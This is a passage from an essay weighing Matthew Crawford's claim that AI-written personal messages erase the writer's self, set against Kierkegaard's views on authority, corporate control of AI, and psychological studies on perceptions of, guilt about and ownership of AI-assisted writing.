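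Even if LLMs can be original, their users may come to write alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' texts more similar, mainly by drawing the Indian participants toward American styles. The editing experiment by Baumler and colleagues gives similar evidence, since people's revised drafts stayed closer to the machine's style than to their own.

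This is a real loss, but it affects a culture more than any one family, because each bride hears only one toast even if a thousand fathers give nearly the same one. And if a father struggles alone with his toast and arrives at an ordinary sentence, that he is proud of her, he has not erased himself.

### Fathers, schoolmasters and authority

The most disputable idea Crawford takes from Kierkegaard is about authority. On his reading, relations of authority produce real attachments, those attachments make rebellion possible, and people become individuals through both. In this view, a society that treats everyone as an interchangeable equal gives them an excuse to avoid this process.

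There is some truth in this as an account of growing up. A teenager learns what he cares about partly by fighting someone who can say no. But Kierkegaard's list of relationships is longer than the one Crawford quotes. It also includes king and subject, and men and women, whose union he describes as "woman's weakness and man's strength". Crawford needs a reason to accept the authority of fathers and schoolmasters but not that of kings and husbands. The best reason available is that children really do depend on adults for a while. That justifies an authority that prepares them to do without it, as the good parent does in Tocqueville's comparison.

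It doesn't follow that adults need authority to remain individuals. Sisters, friends and spouses quarrel as equals and sometimes forgive each other. Kierkegaard's polite father and son lack the willingness to risk a quarrel, which equals can have too. A pupil who discusses how the school should be run isn't necessarily detached from it, and may care about it a good deal more than one who is only afraid of the master.

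Crawford quotes Kierkegaard's complaint but leaves out his remedy. Kierkegaard thought each person had to go through the levelling and learn to stand alone before God, where all are equal. He did not expect a return to strong fathers to help. He thought that no leader, association or nation could stop the levelling, and that there was no use calling for another Martin Luther. Kaufmann reads him as mourning the loss of authority, but the obedience Kierkegaard cared about most was obedience to God.

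### Who owns the means of thinking

In his writing on politics and business, Crawford connects the anonymous mass to the companies that own the technology. In his Heritage paper, he borrows Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody" and says AI promises to be a Nobody on a global scale. He points out that a judge has to explain a decision, while even the builders of an AI system cannot reconstruct how it reached its conclusion. But he also says there that talk of neutral algorithms hides the political choices of technology companies. The way LLMs are trained supports him on this, because developers decide what the raters should reward. Particular people at OpenAI therefore did much to shape ChatGPT's manner.

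Crawford turned fully to economic power in December 2025. In the RealClearBooks extract of *Ownership of the Means of Thinking*, he argues that the business case for AI depends on the hope of replacing human judgment. Because training takes so much data and capital, he expects a few companies to dominate thinking as they dominate other markets. He sees consequences for social class, for institutions whose authority rests on expertise, and for the universities that certify that expertise.

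As Leithart explains, the essay compares this with cars. Volkswagen and Mercedes plan to charge buyers of their electric models a monthly fee for the best performance, and BMW plans to charge a subscription for heated seats. Buyers keep paying for something they already bought, and people may end up renting their tools for thinking on the same terms. *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (Crawford, 2006) raised an earlier version of this worry when it asked readers to reconsider the value of manual competence at a time when few of them had much need for it. A driver who can't fix anything depends on the dealer, and a person who can no longer write a difficult letter without ChatGPT depends on OpenAI's prices. Models that people can download and run themselves reduce that dependence on a company, but they don't bring back the skill.

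Ownership and self-erasure are separate problems, though. A father who owned his model and ran it at home would be just as absent from the toast it wrote. He can refuse to use AI by spending an evening writing the toast himself, but a clerk whose employer requires AI for every letter may have to risk her job to refuse.

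## What studies of AI-written personal messages show

Crawford's essay reports no experiments, but psychologists and computer scientists have since run several on people who let AI write for them, and the results bear on parts of his argument. If a father lets AI write his toast, three things might go wrong. The guests might think less of him if they found out. He might lack what psychologists call psychological ownership, the feeling that the toast is his own. Or he might understand himself and his daughter less well than if he had looked for the words, which is the loss that Crawford alleges. Questionnaires can measure reputation and ownership fairly well, but self-knowledge is harder to measure because people can't report an insight they missed. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with 28 people.

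### What readers think of the sender

Scott Claessens and two colleagues ran six studies with 3,935 British participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They asked participants what they thought of someone who uses AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. Participants held these views even when the person finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. They were far less critical of people who used AI for code and schedules.

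Participants also thought less of the outsourced work itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, explains the pattern by saying that people take a lack of effort as a sign that the words are less the sender's own and that the sender cares less.

Many people therefore share Crawford's unease about the toast, but their judgments can't show that his explanation of it is right. Participants were guessing at the sender's motives and may have guessed wrong. A man who dreads speaking in public may turn to ChatGPT because he cares a great deal about his daughter's wedding.

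Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar studied how large the penalty can be and whether senders usually incur it. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 647 American adults imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written the email word by word, and others that a chatbot had generated all of it. They told a further group that it could be either, and told the rest nothing about its origin. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness.

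Participants who believed that a chatbot had written the email rated Alex about 1.7 standard deviations lower than those who believed Alex wrote it. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But participants who were told nothing about who wrote it rated Alex just as highly as those who believed Alex did. Even those who knew that it could have been either Alex or a chatbot gave ratings that implied only about a one-in-five chance that it was a chatbot.

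Their trust was not well founded. In the same sample, 46 percent of respondents said they had used a chatbot in the past two weeks to write or edit a message. On average, respondents guessed that only 34 percent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so.

Seven months later Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 other Americans and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologizing for a canceled dinner, and got the same results. People who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised Molnar. When participants knew about the AI, they judged that the sender had put in less thought and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Those two judgments accounted for the whole penalty, much as Claessens and his colleagues would predict.

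*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) is a study of strangers getting to know each other. AI-generated replies created more closeness than human ones, but only when people thought a human had written them.

Zhu and Molnar's result may not apply directly to a wedding. Their participants had never met Alex and had read none of his other emails, whereas a bride knows how her father talks. The scenarios were also imaginary, the AI had always written the entire message, and people may have grown more suspicious since. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, notes that people in academia already watch for AI. He suggests that anyone who wants to come across as heartfelt should phone, leave a voicemail or speak in person. This advice would not help much with a toast, because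 a father delivers it in person even if AI wrote the words.

Still, the father in Grand Rapids could probably have read out ChatGPT's version to warm applause. Crawford's complaint would apply even if nobody noticed. The social harm comes almost entirely from being found out, so if Crawford is right about the loss he describes, fear of embarrassment will do little to protect people from it.

### Guilt and greeting cards

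Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, describe five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined using AI to write to people they loved. The messages included emails of appreciation, birthday cards and love letters, and in every case participants said they would feel guiltier than if they had written the message themselves.

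Givi and colleagues conclude that people feel guilty about AI-written messages because they are taking credit for someone else's words. People felt just as guilty about a message that a friend had secretly written for them, but felt no guilt about a greeting card with a printed message, since everyone knows that the signer didn't write it. In *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, Hass (2026) likewise finds that people feel guilty because they see the act as dishonest. The guilt was stronger when the message was for someone close and weaker when it was never delivered.

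The result for the friend supports one part of Crawford's position, since his argument also has to treat ChatGPT and the godmother alike.

The greeting card is harder for Crawford to explain. Someone who signs a store-bought card hasn't searched for the words either, apart from choosing among a few dozen cards. If people felt guilty about skipping the search, the card should bother them at least a little, and an undelivered letter should bother them as much as a delivered one, since both skip the same work. In these experiments, the guilt depended instead on deceiving another person. Crawford could reply that guilt is a poor guide to self-erasure, because people who have slipped into speaking like everyone else don't usually notice it. That is a fair reply, but it means he can't count the guilt as evidence for his argument.

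The guilt is also imagined, and people may predict more of it than they would feel. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's first sample had recently used a chatbot to help with a message to someone, so whatever guilt they felt had not stopped them. Some of those messages were probably work emails or needed only a little editing, and few people feel bad about either.

Disclosing AI use does more to prevent guilt than to protect a reputation. A father who announces that ChatGPT wrote his toast isn't deceiving anyone, so on Givi and colleagues' account he has little to feel guilty about. But the British participants thought less of people who used AI for personal messages even when they were open about it. If he keeps quiet, he may feel guilty, but people will probably still think well of him. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate without being judged for it "unless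 they admit that they used AI. And why would they?"

### When AI rewrites a person's own story

Crawford's argument also covers the accounts that people give themselves, such as his changing view of what he did at eighteen. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when an AI revises such an account. In the summer of 2024 they asked 28 people to write about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each account using a technique from cognitive therapy. It picked out the negative thoughts, challenged them, put them in more balanced terms and linked them to the writer's values and goals, so "I failed" might become "I am learning". The new version kept the first person, so participants read a more hopeful story in which they still seemed to be speaking.

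Participants rated their own account and their feelings after writing, and then did the same for the AI's version. These were the average changes:

| What participants rated | Scale | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the text | 1–5 | −1.93 | 79% went down |
| Fit with their current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 68% went down |
| Fit with the self they aspired to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 54% went up |
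| Negative feelings | 1–5 | −0.61 | 61% went down |
| Intensity of emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 | 75% went down |

Positive feelings hardly changed. The fall in ownership is the least surprising result, since GPT-4o had written the second version. The improvement in mood is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group, and people who have just described something upsetting may calm down over the next few minutes whatever they read. All but one of the participants were graduate students, none reported a current mental health diagnosis, and each took part in a single session.

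These results might still worry Crawford, because people felt better after reading a story they considered less true to who they were. Someone who did this often might come to prefer the flattering version. But a poor fit with the current self doesn't prove that the AI got the person wrong. A student who writes that she is a complete failure may mistakenly feel that the description fits her perfectly. Cognitive therapy exists partly because how people describe their own lives can mislead them.

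The interviews are more informative about self-knowledge than the ratings are, and they contain evidence on both sides. One woman was thinking over a past relationship when she read the word "beneficial" in the AI's version, and she said she had not thought about the relationship in that way before. She had not searched for the word, but because she recognized that it fitted, it gave her some of the self-knowledge that Taylor credits to the search. Another participant had been trying to feel and to phrase things at the same time while writing, and he found that reading the AI's version let him think about the experience itself.

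Others lost something they valued. One woman had used metaphors to record how she worried right up to the last moment, and the AI turned this into a story with a happy ending. She said it had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another participant compared reading the new version to watching themselves act in a television drama. Even the woman who welcomed "beneficial" objected when the AI wrote plans for her in the first person, and asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several people said they would accept the same ideas more readily if the AI addressed them as "you".

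All 28 had written their own account before they saw the AI's. The woman who missed the jagged parts could tell they were gone because she had already written them herself. Someone who types in three facts and asks for a finished story has nothing to compare it with, and may never notice what it leaves out. So Yang and colleagues tested a milder practice than the one Crawford attacks, and their interviews give some support to Fourie's advice to write first and ask for help afterwards.

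A proper test of Crawford's claim would need people with something real to say to someone they know. Researchers could have some of them write alone and give others a finished text. A few weeks later, everyone could describe the relationship again without help, and the other person in it could judge which descriptions showed more understanding. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure what people had learned instead of how they felt about a text.

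### Can better software make the words feel like one's own?

Designers might be able to fix the problem that AI text feels like somebody else's, if not its other problems. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tried two ways of doing so with 176 people who each wrote three professional texts. Participants wrote an email without AI. For a project proposal they could ask GPT-4o to suggest the next sentence, and for a cover letter they could ask "Emma", the same model acting as a friendly style coach. Half also supplied a sample of their earlier writing, which the program used to make its suggestions sound more like them.

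On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The coach therefore made little difference. Matching the suggestions to people's style helped more, raising ownership by 0.43 points. Some of the drop from the email may reflect the kind of text rather than the AI's help, because nobody wrote the proposal or the cover letter without AI. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without matched suggestions, since both groups did the same tasks.

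Suggestions made up roughly 30 percent of the assisted texts, and matching the writer's style raised that share by about five percentage points. People given matched suggestions wrote less of the text themselves but felt more strongly that it was theirs. Baumler and colleagues found a similar mismatch when participants judged edited AI drafts to be as true to their style as their own writing. A program that had read all of the father's old emails could make a toast feel more like his, even though he would have put no more effort into finding the words. If Crawford is right, this would be worse, because the father would lose the feeling of strangeness that might have led him to put the draft aside.

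Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short requests to an AI more tedious to send. In their first experiment, 29 people asked an OpenAI model for short stories about three given nouns. With an ordinary chat window, the median request was 15 words long. Joshi and Vogel then added a penalty for requests under 150 words. Depending on the version, people had to hold down the send button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The penalty shrank as they wrote more.

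The median request grew to 35 words with the button and 49 with the slider. The median rating for ownership of the finished story, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 28 to 41 with the button and 47.5 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary window first, so practice may explain part of the increase. In a second experiment with 30 new people, the program also showed suggestions for what to add, such as a question about how the characters' relationship affected the story. The median request then reached about 150 words with the button and the slider, but ownership ratings were not significantly higher than in the first experiment.

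Participants' sense of ownership correlated more closely with mental demand and effort than with the length of the request. One participant said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". But moving a slider 200 times doesn't teach people anything about their story. A father could feel that a toast was his because he had spent an evening struggling with the software, without having learned anything about his daughter.

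The longer requests are more promising, because people had to decide what they wanted in the story before the AI wrote it. Some participants said the delay gave them time to reflect and led them to add detail. But 150 words takes about a minute to say aloud, so a father who has typed that much about his daughter has already written about a minute of his toast.
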